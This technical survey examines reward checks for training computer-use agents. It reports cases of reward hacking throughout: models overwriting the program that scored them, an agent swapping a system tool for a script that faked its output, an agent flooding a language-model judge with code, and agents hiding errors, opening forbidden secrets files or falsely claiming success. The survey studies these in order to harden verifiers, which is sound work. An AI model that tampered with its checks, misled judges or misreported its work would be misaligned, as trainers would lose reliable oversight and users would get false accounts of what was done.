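A trainer can run a state check and a screen judge on thousands of rollouts and have people read only some of the disagreements. Wei and colleagues automated most of this. They had a strong agent attempt 450 fairly easy tasks and saved each final state. A language model then judged every condition from the screenshots and the final state, and a program compared the model's answers with the state check's.

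The two disagreed on at least one condition in 159 tasks. In 76 of these, the check was wrong. In the darktable task, for example, it looked for photo tags in the wrong database. About one task in six had a faulty check, even though the checking programs had already passed their own tests. A coding agent then tried to repair the faulty checks. It could change a check or its documentation, but not the task or the saved state. It repaired 68 of the 76 within three attempts, including 47 on the first.

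"Repaired" here means that the check now agrees with the language model, which can be wrong. If the model had mistaken one spreadsheet cell for two, and the process had attributed the disagreement to the check, the repair would have made the check accept the error. The better evidence is that agreement with people on the 120 labeled tasks rose from about 85% to 94%. A careful trainer would have a person confirm each diagnosis before changing the check, then measure the error rates on new rollouts, because a check will do well on the cases used to correct it.

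Comparing the check with the judge cannot reveal an error that both make. Suppose the printer-paper check only tests whether the orders table has a row for two boxes, and the website creates that row before the payment goes through. If the payment fails but the thank-you page still appears, the check and the judge both pass the rollout. Both could also rest on the same misreading of the instruction, especially if the same model wrote the check and acts as the judge. This is another reason to label some of the rollouts on which they agree.

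The judge's stated confidence does not seem to help in choosing which rollouts to review, though using it would take less work. In tests by Wang and colleagues, judges reported high confidence in 95% to 100% of their verdicts, whichever model served as the judge.

### Repeatable is not the same as correct

Screen judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same rollout. Wang and colleagues ran one judge three times on the same 100 rollouts, and its verdict changed on 6 of them with GPT-5-mini and on 4 with Gemini 3 Flash. A deterministic state check always returns the same verdict for the same state, if the application has finished saving.

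A check that follows fixed rules is easier to audit. When it makes a mistake, the trainer can reproduce the mistake, correct the line responsible, and rerun the new version on every saved state. Chae and colleagues defend their checks on similar grounds, calling them "a conservative but reliable foundation" because they follow fixed rules and give auditable verdicts. But fixed rules don't make a check accurate, since a program that passes every rollout also follows a fixed rule and gives the same verdict each time. They also found that about a quarter of the checks were wrong.

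If a judge's mistakes on a rollout are partly random, running it several times and taking a vote will remove some of them, but rerunning a faulty check returns the same wrong answer. The darktable check would have rejected correctly tagged photos in every rollout of that task.

Errors of this kind are concentrated in particular tasks, which affects how large an audit needs to be. Sixteen rollouts of one task may all run into the same fault, so an auditor learns much less about a collection of checks from them than from one rollout of each of sixteen tasks. The average error rate can also be low even when a few checks are always wrong. If 2% of the 32,112 tasks in *CUA-Gym* had such a check, about 640 tasks would be affected, and a policy that found the flaw in one of them could collect the undeserved reward on every attempt at that task.

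## What an agent learns from a faulty or reachable check

Suppose a policy attempts the printer-paper task eight times and succeeds twice. A correct check gives the two successes an advantage of +1.73 and the six failures −0.58. Suppose instead that the check doesn't test the order's status, so it also passes two rollouts in which the payment failed. The true and false successes then all get +1, and the other four rollouts get −1. The table also shows what happens if the check instead rejects one of the two real orders.

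| Rollouts | Correct check | Two failures wrongly passed | One success wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First real order | +1.73 | +1 | +2.65 |
| Second real order | +1.73 | +1 | −0.38 |
| Two orders with failed payments | −0.58 | +1 | −0.38 |
| Four other failures | −0.58 | −1 | −0.38 |

The two false positives direct half of the upward push to rollouts that training should discourage. The false negative still leaves the policy with a strong push toward one correct rollout and only a mild push away from the other correct one. If the check rejected both real orders, the policy would learn nothing from the group. The effect over thousands of groups depends on whether the same mistake recurs for the same reason.

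### Random errors and repeatable ones

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, mostly for mathematics and code. It calls an error random if it depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the response, such as its format. A policy can exploit systematic errors by learning to produce or avoid that feature, but random errors give it no such feature to learn.

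With random errors, a failed rollout earns an average reward of f, the false-positive rate, and a successful one earns 1 − m, where m is the false-negative rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − f − m

A perfect check has J = 1. With f = 5% and m = 15%, J is 0.8, so the average reward gap between success and failure is 80% as large as with a perfect check, and learning is slower. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, scales the gap by a further factor. At J = 0 the reward doesn't distinguish success from failure, and below 0 failure earns more than success on average.

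Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. The formula is only a rough guide, though, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, and in a separate experiment on code, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

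The missing status test in the printer-paper check is a systematic error because the check always rewards an unpaid order. Gupta and Joshi call such a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger (the feature that causes the error) often enough for training to reinforce it. They cite arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who planted triggers in a checker. The harm grew with how often the trigger initially appeared and how much it raised the reward. A trigger involving the word "python" cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another, which rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", left the share at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time raised the reward too little for the model to exploit it.

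By this reasoning, the same fault is more dangerous on a hard task. Suppose the check accepts an unpaid order half the time. A policy that places a real order in one attempt out of ten could earn five times as much reward by never paying, while a policy that succeeds nine times out of ten would lose reward.

Systematic false negatives also affect what an agent learns. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. Similarly, if a check rejects every order with express delivery, the policy will learn to choose standard delivery even when the user hasn't asked for it.

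### A leak that did not grow

Systematic false positives don't always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on a widely used set of programming tasks whose original tests are too weak. Zhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan before running the experiment. One group of models was rewarded for passing the original tests, of which there were about three per task, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 tasks and the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model.

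The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks scored with the larger test set, the models trained on weak tests were only 0.20 points worse, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was ruled out with 95% confidence. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. But the false positive rate was already at its long-run level in the first training steps and did not grow over 400 steps, and the untrained model produced the same wrong outputs. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model already made without teaching it to seek them out.

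This result may differ from the "python" case because there was no single habit for the policy to learn. The "python" trigger worked on every task, while the 55 wrong programs that Zhang examined in the most common category of false positive were all different. For state checks, this suggests looking first for faults that many tasks share. Several hundred checks with unrelated gaps might inflate the reward without changing the policy much, but one shared function that counts unpaid orders as confirmed would reward the same shortcut in every shopping task. Nobody has tested this on interfaces, and Zhang's models were small and trained only briefly on short programs.

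Zhang's method for finding the leaks should apply more easily to computer-use agents than the result does. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and flagged those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The flags closely predicted which tasks would later give false rewards (rank correlation 0.80). A trainer could run the starting policy 16 times on each task and score the rollouts twice, once with the training check and once with a stricter one that also rejects unexpected changes in the state diff. Tasks where the two scores often differ need repair first.

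### Evidence from agents

Gupta and Joshi are nearly right that no training studies of agentic verification exist yet, but two papers offer partial evidence. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained computer-use agents with rewards from a screen judge. They labeled a sample of rollouts by hand, tested several versions of the judge on it, and trained a separate model with each version. The table shows each version's precision and its recall, the share of real successes that it passed. The last column gives success on *OSWorld* tasks in a browser, an email program and a media player.

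| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees all screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| Also reads the agent's own comments | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| Sees all screenshots, must pass a repeated vote | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The judge with the highest precision produced the best agent, even though it rejected nearly half of the real successes. Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives, probably because the policy learns what to do from a positive reward but only what to avoid from a negative one. The differences are small, and one trained agent's scores had a standard deviation of about one point across repeated tests on the whole benchmark, so the exact ranking could be partly luck.

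The result also suggests that the errors were not random. The starting agent completed 17.7% of *OSWorld*'s tasks. If it succeeded equally often in the labeled rollouts, J would be about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.44 for the three judges, the reverse of their order after training. One possible reason is that an agent can influence a judge that reads its comments by claiming success more confidently. It can't influence a check that reads only the database this way, but a check on a read-only task has to read the agent's answer.

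In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report that an agent exploited such a weakness during reinforcement learning. Their environment simulates phone apps that an agent operates through API calls, without screenshots. The checker compares every action that changes the state with a human-written list of actions. A program compares exact values such as email identifiers, and a language model judges free text. In search tasks, the only action on the list is the final message to the user, so the language model determines almost all of the reward.

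In these tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its final message, which overwhelmed the language model and made it return false positives. The published example contains an introduction and a long run of template code, but no answer to the user's question. Adding a general check of the message's style stopped this behavior in later training runs.

An ordinary accuracy test might not have revealed the problem. On 450 hand-labeled attempts, 99% of the checker's passes were correct. But these attempts came from various models doing the benchmark's tasks, so they show little about text that training has shaped to pass the judge. Where a language model has to judge free text, a designer can also limit the text's length and reject code when the task calls for a sentence.

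### Keeping the check out of reach

A policy that can change the check or read the expected answer can earn reward without finding a fault in the check. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment by Wu and Tang in which models could overwrite the program that scored them. One small model, Phi-4-mini, tried to game the evaluator and failed, went back to trying to solve the problems for a while, and later succeeded in gaming it. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its programs were correct. But in a similar experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone.

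Interface benchmarks are vulnerable too. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that an automated agent scored 100% on six of the eight benchmarks and 73% on *OSWorld* without solving any tasks.

Privileged access therefore has to run one way. The reward program may read the agent's environment, but the agent must have no way to read or change the reward program. For the printer-paper task, a safe order of events would be:

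1. The trainer sets up the initial state from outside and removes any set-up scripts from the agent's machine, along with files that contain expected answers.
2. The agent works with only the permissions of an ordinary customer. Its machine holds no database password, cloud key or other credential that belongs to the trainer.
3. When the rollout ends, the trainer cuts off the agent's input and stops any programs it left running, so that nothing can alter the state while the check reads it.
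4. The trainer copies the relevant records to a separate machine, which has its own copy of the check and of every library the check uses.
5. The check returns a number to the training program. Its error messages go to the trainer's logs, where the agent can't read them in a later rollout.

The commands that set, reset and query a clone's state need the same protection. An agent with a browser can type in any address, so the clone should accept these commands only from the trainer's machine.

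*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from terminal tasks of why the fourth step matters. An agent had to configure a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and the check ran a standard system program to list the available resolutions. One agent replaced that program with a script that printed the three expected lines. The check read the program's output correctly, but the agent controlled the program.

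Copying too much from the agent's machine can defeat the separation. In another of their tasks, the first version of the separated checker received a whole folder from that machine, so test files the agent had put there could replace the genuine ones. They fixed this by copying only the file the task required the agent to change.

Fully separating the check from the agent is harder for desktop software, because some state exists only inside the running application. A spreadsheet check may need LibreOffice, which runs on the agent's machine, to save the file first. The trainer can then copy the file and read it elsewhere. If the check has to query the running application, the trainer should assume the agent may have influenced the reply and, where possible, compare it with a saved file.

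### Agents that can also type commands

On many desktops, an agent limited to screenshots and clicks can still open a terminal, which may let it reach the backend. Some recent systems give the agent this kind of access on purpose. Lai and colleagues had a language model write APIs for several Ubuntu applications, so their agent can call a function instead of making a series of clicks. *CUA-Master* (2026) lets an agent mix mouse actions with shell commands (text commands to the operating system) in the same rollout.

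*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents both a graphical interface and a command line for 16 desktop applications. Both interfaces can read and change the same application state. For LibreOffice, the commands include its programming interface, UNO, which state checks also use, so the agent can read and edit a document through the same channel the checker uses to read it. Shi and colleagues trained their model only to imitate rollouts that a screen judge had scored highly, so it had no reward to exploit through trial and error.

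In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on the same 3,000 tasks with executable checks. The version with shell access completed 53.6% of *OSWorld* in an average of 14.0 steps, while the version without it completed 50.4% in an average of 22.1 steps. These gains are a practical reason to accept the extra risk of shell access.

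Shell access also lets an agent check its own work. In the *HybridCUA* model's rollouts, 98.4% of the steps that verified results used shell commands. In one essay-formatting task, the agent reopened the saved file to confirm the font size and line spacing. An agent that could read the orders table could likewise tell whether a thank-you page corresponded to a real order.

Write access is more dangerous. If anything besides the shop's own software can create a row in the orders table, that row doesn't show that the shop accepted an order. An agent that can insert the row directly can pass the check, but the shop ships nothing. In a clone, an order placed through the shop's software and a row inserted directly may leave exactly the same final state. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a similar problem in training for code, where an agent may pass the tests by retrieving the original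 fix instead of working one out.

Direct editing is sometimes a legitimate way to do the task. If the task is to change the line spacing in an essay, a Python script can produce the same document as the menus, and most users won't care which the agent used. The designer has to decide whether the record is the result the user wants, as with the essay, or only evidence that something happened elsewhere, as with the order. If it is only evidence, the backend should run on a machine or account that the agent's shell can't write to, and any commands the agent gets should go through the application's normal rules, including payment.

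Chen and colleagues ran their agents in virtual machines that had no access to real accounts, and they reset the machines after every rollout. This protects users from the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't stop an agent from tampering with a check that runs on its machine during the same rollout.

### Signs of exploitation during training

The clearest warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising while audited success stalls. To detect this, a trainer has to repeat the audit during training on fresh rollouts from the current policy. Whether the gap between the two grows matters more than its size. In Zhang's experiment, the weak tests inflated the reward throughout but did no measurable harm. In a logic experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker's reward and a stricter measure began to diverge around step 250, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale.

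Audits need to be frequent because a policy can change quickly. Five of ten mathematics runs rewarded by a language-model judge collapsed. Most of the collapsed models settled on empty answers, typically within about 170 steps, so an audit every 500 steps could have missed the whole change. Between audits, a simple program can flag warning signs, such as rollouts that pass without opening the checkout page or final messages that become nearly identical across tasks. A drop in suspicious behavior doesn't prove that a policy is safe, since the models that could overwrite their evaluator also backed off from doing so before they succeeded.

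Trainers can also plant loopholes and watch for their use. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places known weaknesses in terminal tasks so that a program can detect exactly when an agent exploits one. An earlier environment of this kind contained a hidden file with the solution and flagged any agent that read it. A similar decoy could be added to a computer-use environment to show whether the policy is looking for shortcuts, but it would not show whether the policy has found an unplanned one. It may be better to keep the flag out of the reward, because a policy that loses reward for opening the decoy may learn only to avoid that file.

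### Repairing the check and the policy

Correcting the check after an audit reveals exploitation may not be enough, since the policy has already learned to exploit it. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect checker in place of the faulty one at every tenth training step kept the model from getting permanently stuck but still slowed its learning. Preventing the worst collapse required a perfect checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Going back to a version of the policy saved before the exploitation began is probably safer. Methods that correct the reward for known error rates assume more random errors, and their developers have not tested them on exploitable ones.

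The trainer should also search for cheating in the rollouts that the agent imitates before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues trained six coding models on examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Many computer-use agents also start by imitating rollouts that a check or judge passed, so an early false positive could have a similar effect.

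It is better to find the weaknesses before training. Zeng and colleagues automated this with what they call a hacker-fixer loop:

1. They move the checker to a separate machine and list the files it may receive.
2. One model, the hacker, reads the checker's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task.
3. Another, the fixer, examines any successful attack and changes the checker, the list of files or the agent's environment.
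4. The system rejects the repair if it removes a necessary test or fails a known correct solution. A model that hasn't seen the checker must also still be able to solve the task.
5. The hacker attacks the repaired version, and the loop continues until the attacks fail or the budget runs out.

They ran the loop with a relatively weak model, then had stronger models attack the result. The table shows what percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts succeeded on 102 terminal tasks, first when it solved the tasks honestly and then when it attacked the checks under three conditions.

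| Version of the tasks | Honest solving | Attack with no help | Attack with published exploits | Attack with the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Checker on a separate machine | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation blocked most published exploits but did little against an attacker who could read the checker's code, because the remaining faults were in what the checker accepted. The repairs helped with those faults, but almost two-thirds of the attacks by someone who had read the code still worked. In reinforcement learning, the policy wouldn't normally see the code, but it gets thousands of attempts and a reward whenever one works, so the success rate of attackers without the code probably understates the danger.

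The tests in step 4 were essential. Without them, the repairs made informed attacks slightly less successful (57.5%), but honest solving fell to 71.2% because the fixer had blocked cheating partly by rejecting correct work. State checks for interfaces already reject some correct work, as Dong and colleagues found for *OSWorld*, so a trainer who tightens a check should rerun it on a varied set of correct rollouts before using it.

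This loop has not yet been used in a reinforcement learning run, and its tasks all involved terminals or programming. Adapting it to a clone would mean giving the hacker the same screenshots and clicks as the policy, plus the check's code. On the printer-paper task, the hacker might soon discover that an order with a failed payment earns the full reward.

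## What a reward on the final state leaves untaught

Suppose the repairs succeed, and the check for the printer-paper task gives full reward exactly when the database holds one paid order for two boxes. Training will then favor any behavior that produces that record. This check has an advantage over a screen judge, because an agent gains nothing by only making the task look finished on the screen.

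*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when a human evaluator sees only part of what an agent did. In one example, an agent installs graphics software by typing commands, and a person compares attempts by reading the log. The agent can suppress error messages. If the person rarely suspects this, a failed installation with a clean log looks better than the same failure with a visible error, so the agent learns to hide its errors. In a small simulation, the agent stopped hiding them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

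Let J be the average true value of a policy's attempts, and J_obs their average value as the evaluator estimates it. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Training raises J_obs. If the result looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse, the left side must be larger than it is for that best policy, so either E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for a policy that looks better because E⁺ is higher. Their term overjustification covers a policy that gives up real value to lower E⁻, for example by filling the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

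A screen judge could encourage an agent to hide errors and to take unnecessary steps that display its work. The agent might learn to close an error dialog before declaring success, or to open a music player's queue just to show the songs in it, since judges have failed correct rollouts that never opened the queue. A state check rewards neither habit. The theory behind this concern doesn't fit computer-use agents exactly, because it assumes a policy that sees the full state, and these agents see only the screen. But training will reinforce any action that raises the reward, whether or not the agent could know that the action misleads anyone.

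A final-state check is also incomplete. It tests the state a rollout ended in but not the steps that led there, so the same equation applies to anything the user cares about in those steps.

### Different routes to the same state

*CUA-Gym* acknowledges that its rewards cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state. An agent told to fix a typo in a shared document could delete the document and retype it. The final text would be correct, but colleagues would have had no document until the agent finished, and a crash halfway through would have lost it.

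In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) measured how often agents take a forbidden route. Command-line agents had to replace a leaked key in a mock cloud without opening other services' secrets. Three Claude models opened another service's secrets file in 11 of 24 attempts, each time by searching the whole code repository for the leaked key. A check of the final state would have missed this. When the instructions restated the rule at that step, the count fell to 0 of 24, so clearer instructions may solve some of the problem without changing the reward.

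*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) evaluates agents' procedures as well as their outcomes. It found that 27% to 78% of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark involved a violation, such as skipping a required policy check, according to Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). These tests of existing models show that agents often reach good outcomes in bad ways, but not that final-state rewards cause this.

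The remedy is to check a log of what happened during the rollout. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOpt*, built training tasks for agents that act through function calls. One task was to archive certain files and then delete the originals. Its first check passed an agent that also made an archive nobody had asked for. The repaired version compares the whole file system with the expected result and also reads the action history. Simplified, the history test might be:

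```python
def allowed_route(changes, named_files):
    archived = set()
    for change in changes:
        if change.file not in named_files:
            return False
        if change.kind == "archive":
            archived.add(change.file)
        elif change.kind != "delete" or change.file not in archived:
            return False
    return True
```

Checking a log of changes fails an agent that deletes a file before archiving it, even if the agent later restores the file and ends in the right state. A log of changes doesn't show that an agent opened a secrets file, so if the task forbids reading something, the log has to include reads. The agent must also be unable to access the log. In Ghosh, a separate process signs each command, network request and forbidden file access as it happens. In a clone, the server can log every request it receives.

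Listing forbidden events is safer than requiring a particular sequence of steps, because most tasks can be done in several ways. An agent that types a wrong word and then undoes it has usually done no harm.

### When the agent can look and when it can only guess

A correct check can also base the reward on facts that never appear on screen. Suppose one payment in five fails, the same thank-you page appears either way, and the reward is 1 for exactly one paid order. The table gives the average reward for three ways of continuing in two versions of the shop. The order history lists only paid orders in one version and lists every order as "processing" in the other.

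| After the thank-you page, the agent | History lists only paid orders | History lists every order |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Opens the history and orders once more if no order is there | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Orders again without looking | 0.32 | 0.32 |

When the payment history is accurate, checking it raises the agent's expected reward, as does reopening a document to confirm that it saved. When the history is uninformative, the agent can do no better than stop, and one rollout in five earns 0 after the same screens and actions that earn 1 in the others. In a typical group, GRPO gives each of these unlucky rollouts an advantage of −2 and each lucky one +0.5. These errors cancel on average, but they slow learning. Since the trainer decides which payments fail, it can discard rollouts whose failure the agent could not have discovered.

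The effect is different when the hidden fact is the same in every rollout. Suppose the instruction is to email an invoice to Sarah, the address book has two Sarahs, and the check accepts only one of them. All the rollouts in a group start from the same state, so the same Sarah is right every time and training rewards choosing her. The policy may memorize the answer or pick up a habit, such as choosing the first name in the list. If the first name is right in 70% of the training tasks, this habit gets an average reward of 0.7, and the agent will keep guessing when a real user has two contacts with the same name.

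Huang and colleagues found this fault in a task with an ambiguous request to cancel a booking. The agent could pass by guessing which booking the user meant, so they changed the check to require the agent to clarify this with the user first. The new check accepted only clarifications with a question mark, so they removed that condition in another round. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) instead trains phone agents to abstain when key evidence on the screen is missing or contradictory, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning.

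### Asking for information and asking for permission

A final-state reward will teach the agent to ask which Sarah the user means, if the simulated user can answer, because the answer makes success more likely. But it won't teach the agent to ask for permission, because an order placed with the user's approval leaves the same row in the database as one placed without it, and asking uses up a step.

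Awadallah and colleagues use a separate verifier for this. It looks at critical points, where the agent should consult the user before acting. A language model classifies each task by three questions: whether the user has authorized the irreversible step, whether the instruction contains all the task details, and whether it contains all the personal information needed. The answers give eight cases, each with its own expected behavior. For example:

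- If the user asks for a flight and gives no details, the agent should collect the missing information, fill in the forms and ask before submitting.
- If the user names a room and dates but has not authorized the booking, the agent should fill in what it knows, ask for the rest and then ask permission.
- If the user gives every detail and says "Submit it", the agent should submit without pausing.

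The last case matters because an agent that always asks would otherwise score perfectly. The verifier rejects any rollout that passes a critical point without approval. The team used it to select rollouts for a model to imitate, so it has not been tested as a reward. The resulting models, trained to continue after getting approval, stopped at critical points about as often as their predecessor, which was trained never to go past them. The comparison doesn't show how much the verifier contributed.

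The trainer could record when the simulated user approves an order and require the approval to come before the order. The trainer could also have the user sometimes refuse, for instance because the total is too high. If the user would refuse in a fifth of the tasks, the correct final state in those tasks is no order. An agent that never asks can then succeed in at most 80% of tasks, so even a final-state check will favor asking.

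### Whether the agent's report is true

An agent's final report to the user cannot change the database. Two rollouts that differ only in this report therefore earn the same final-state reward, so on average training favors neither true reports nor false ones. The reward does favor trying again over stopping early to admit failure, because stopping earns 0 and another attempt might earn 1.

Huang and colleagues recorded two training rollouts in which the agent tried to deliver audio clips by a route that needed permission, and the system rejected the attempt. The agent apologized for the error in one rollout and claimed to have delivered the clips in the other. In both, it later got permission, delivered the clips by an approved route, and received full reward.

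Trained agents often make false reports about their work. Advani examined 1,730 failed customer-service attempts. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in nearly half of the failures, for example by confirming a refund that was not in the database. In telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result, the share was only 3%. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents to review sets of files. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or did not mention that they had missed files. Neither study tested whether final-state rewards cause false reports.

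The trainer already has what it needs to score the agent's report. *MCAIR* (2026) describes each attempt by whether the agent completed the task and whether its report claims completion. A report is unfaithful if it claims completion of a task the agent did not complete. In computer-use training, the state check shows whether the task was completed. The agent's final declaration of success or failure can serve as the claim, so no language model has to interpret the text. This is safer than using a judge that reads the whole conversation. Advani tested five such judges and found that confident closing messages misled them.

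Suppose the reward is 1 for a completed task reported as done, b for an uncompleted task reported as not done, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. An agent that can see the outcome gets p + (1 − p)b on average by trying, which is more than the b it would get for giving up at once. An agent that can't see the outcome and always claims success gets only p on average, so it would do better to give up and report the task as not done whenever p is less than b.

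Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this kind of threshold in small language models. One experiment gave a reward of b for "I don't know" and r for a correct answer to a school mathematics problem. They predicted that the model would keep answering if pr was greater than b, where p is its chance of answering correctly. No run above this threshold collapsed into almost always giving up. In their logic experiments, some models just below the threshold recovered because practice raised p quickly enough. When the reward was random, with the same average at the start, every run below the threshold collapsed.

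They recommend starting training with a high ratio of r to b and lowering it once the model succeeds more often. For a computer-use agent, this means keeping b close to 0 at first and raising it later. Any positive b breaks the rule that an untouched environment should score 0, so the trainer should track completed tasks separately.

An agent's report often contains more than a claim of success. In a programming task from Ghosh, the agent must state the result of its last test run in a fixed format. Every correct program fails one of the 17 tests, so the true result is "failed". The reward program compares the agent's statement with the recorded run. An agent that reports a run it never made scores 0, even if its program is correct. A shopping agent could state the order number and total in fixed fields, and the reward program could compare them with the orders table.

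### Several actions per screenshot

Final-state rewards can also produce habits nobody planned. During training, the smaller *CUA-Gym* model began to send several actions at once without waiting for a new screenshot, such as clicking File, Export and PDF in a single step. It went from about one action per step to between 1.4 and 1.9, and its rollouts became 33% to 45% shorter with no loss of performance. *CUA-Gym* attributes this to the step limit, since rollouts that finish in time receive more reward than those that run out of steps.

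Batching actions saves time and money. It may also reduce some timing errors, because the screen has less time to change when the model doesn't stop to think between clicks. But every action after the first in a batch relies on a guess about what the previous one did. *CUA-Gym* reports that the model didn't batch actions with uncertain results, such as those that wait for a network response. This finding comes from reading rollouts, and the paper doesn't count exceptions. Some of what the model learned about which actions are predictable also came from clones, which have no network delay.

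Suppose that on slower live software, a menu or page isn't ready in time after 3% of clicks. An agent that clicks through 20 menus or pages without checking that each has loaded will act on the wrong screen at least once in 46% of its rollouts. It may notice and recover, unless the misplaced click can't be undone.

Research on timing suggests that the risk is real, though none of it tests this model. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, report an average delay of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action on *OSWorld* and cite a finding that a pop-up during such a delay can lower success by 47%. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, showed an agent the same changing screens in two conditions. The agent succeeded 96% of the time when a correct response stayed valid until it acted, and 29% of the time when the response could expire. They built their tasks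 to be time-sensitive, so the gap should be smaller in ordinary office work.

In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source applications. Of these failures, 119 caused wrong behavior with no signal to stop. In one, an agent typed a WhatsApp message but never sent it, because its click on the send button landed on the agent's own status window. If such a click is in the middle of a batch of actions, the agent carries on without seeing the unsent text.

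*Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes a safeguard that stops the batch if the window changes or a wait times out, then gives the agent the current state so that it can plan again. A trainer can also add random delays to the clones, so that batches that depend on fast responses sometimes fail and lose reward. This should teach the agent to look before it acts.

### Combining the scores

Hu and colleagues argue that rewards for computer use should cover the process and recovery from mistakes as well as the outcome, and should combine executable checks with a model's judgment. Awadallah and colleagues already combine three verifiers, which check correctness, behavior at critical points, and efficiency. For efficiency, a language model rates each rollout from 1 to 5, checking for loops and unnecessary actions. They keep a rollout only if it scores at least 4 and passes the other two verifiers.

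Requiring a rollout to complete the task, take an allowed route and report truthfully works well for selecting examples, because the trainer can discard as many rollouts as necessary. In reinforcement learning, the same requirement makes rewards rarer. Suppose a policy completes a hard task in 5% of rollouts, and 80% of those take an allowed route and 70% report truthfully, independently of each other. Only 2.8% of rollouts then earn the reward, and the share of 16-rollout groups with no reward rises from 44% to 63%. Deducting only part of the reward for minor faults would preserve more of the signal, but a serious violation, such as an unapproved payment, should still cancel the whole reward.

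An efficiency score should allow the agent one check of the state before it reports that it has finished. Awadallah and colleagues count repeated checks among the wasteful habits they want to filter out, but a single look at the order history can reveal a failed payment.

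## Testing whether the behaviour transfers to production

An agent can complete every training task as intended and still fail on the production software. Clones leave out logins, adverts and slow servers, so the agent gets no practice with them. A trainer has to test whether practice in clones improves the agent's work in production at all. Whether a state check leads to better production work than a screen judge would in the same clones is a separate question. Several studies address the first question, but there is much less evidence on the second.

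### Code rewards and judge rewards on live apps

Cao and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate recorded actions and trained three copies of it with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. One copy was trained in live WeChat mini-apps, where a vision-language model judged its screenshots. The other two were trained in mock apps, one with rewards from a judge and the other with rewards computed by the apps' own code.

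The base model and the three trained copies then attempted 149 new tasks in the live apps, and people decided which attempts succeeded. The agents also attempted the same tasks in imitation apps, where both the judge and the code scored them. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Training | Live tasks solved (people) | Clone tasks passed (judge) | Clone tasks passed (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
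| None (base model) | 55 | 95 | 58 |
| Live apps, screen judge | 61 | 95 | 66 |
| Clones, screen judge | 62 | 104 | 71 |
| Clones, code reward | 63 | 107 | 73 |

The results for the two reward sources differ by only one live task out of 149. Cao and colleagues take this as confirmation that code gives the more reliable signal, but the difference is too small to support that conclusion.

Even the gain over the base model is uncertain. If the two results came from separate samples of n tasks, with success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) would be

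√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the base model and the code-rewarded agent, this is 5.7 percentage points. The gain was 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of 16.

The agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired test would be more sensitive. McNemar's test ignores the tasks on which two agents got the same result and checks whether the others split more unevenly than chance would predict. If the code-rewarded agent solved ten tasks that the base model failed, and failed two that the base model solved, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. With 20 gains and 12 losses, the figure would be 22%. Both patterns give a net gain of eight tasks, so the published totals fit either one.

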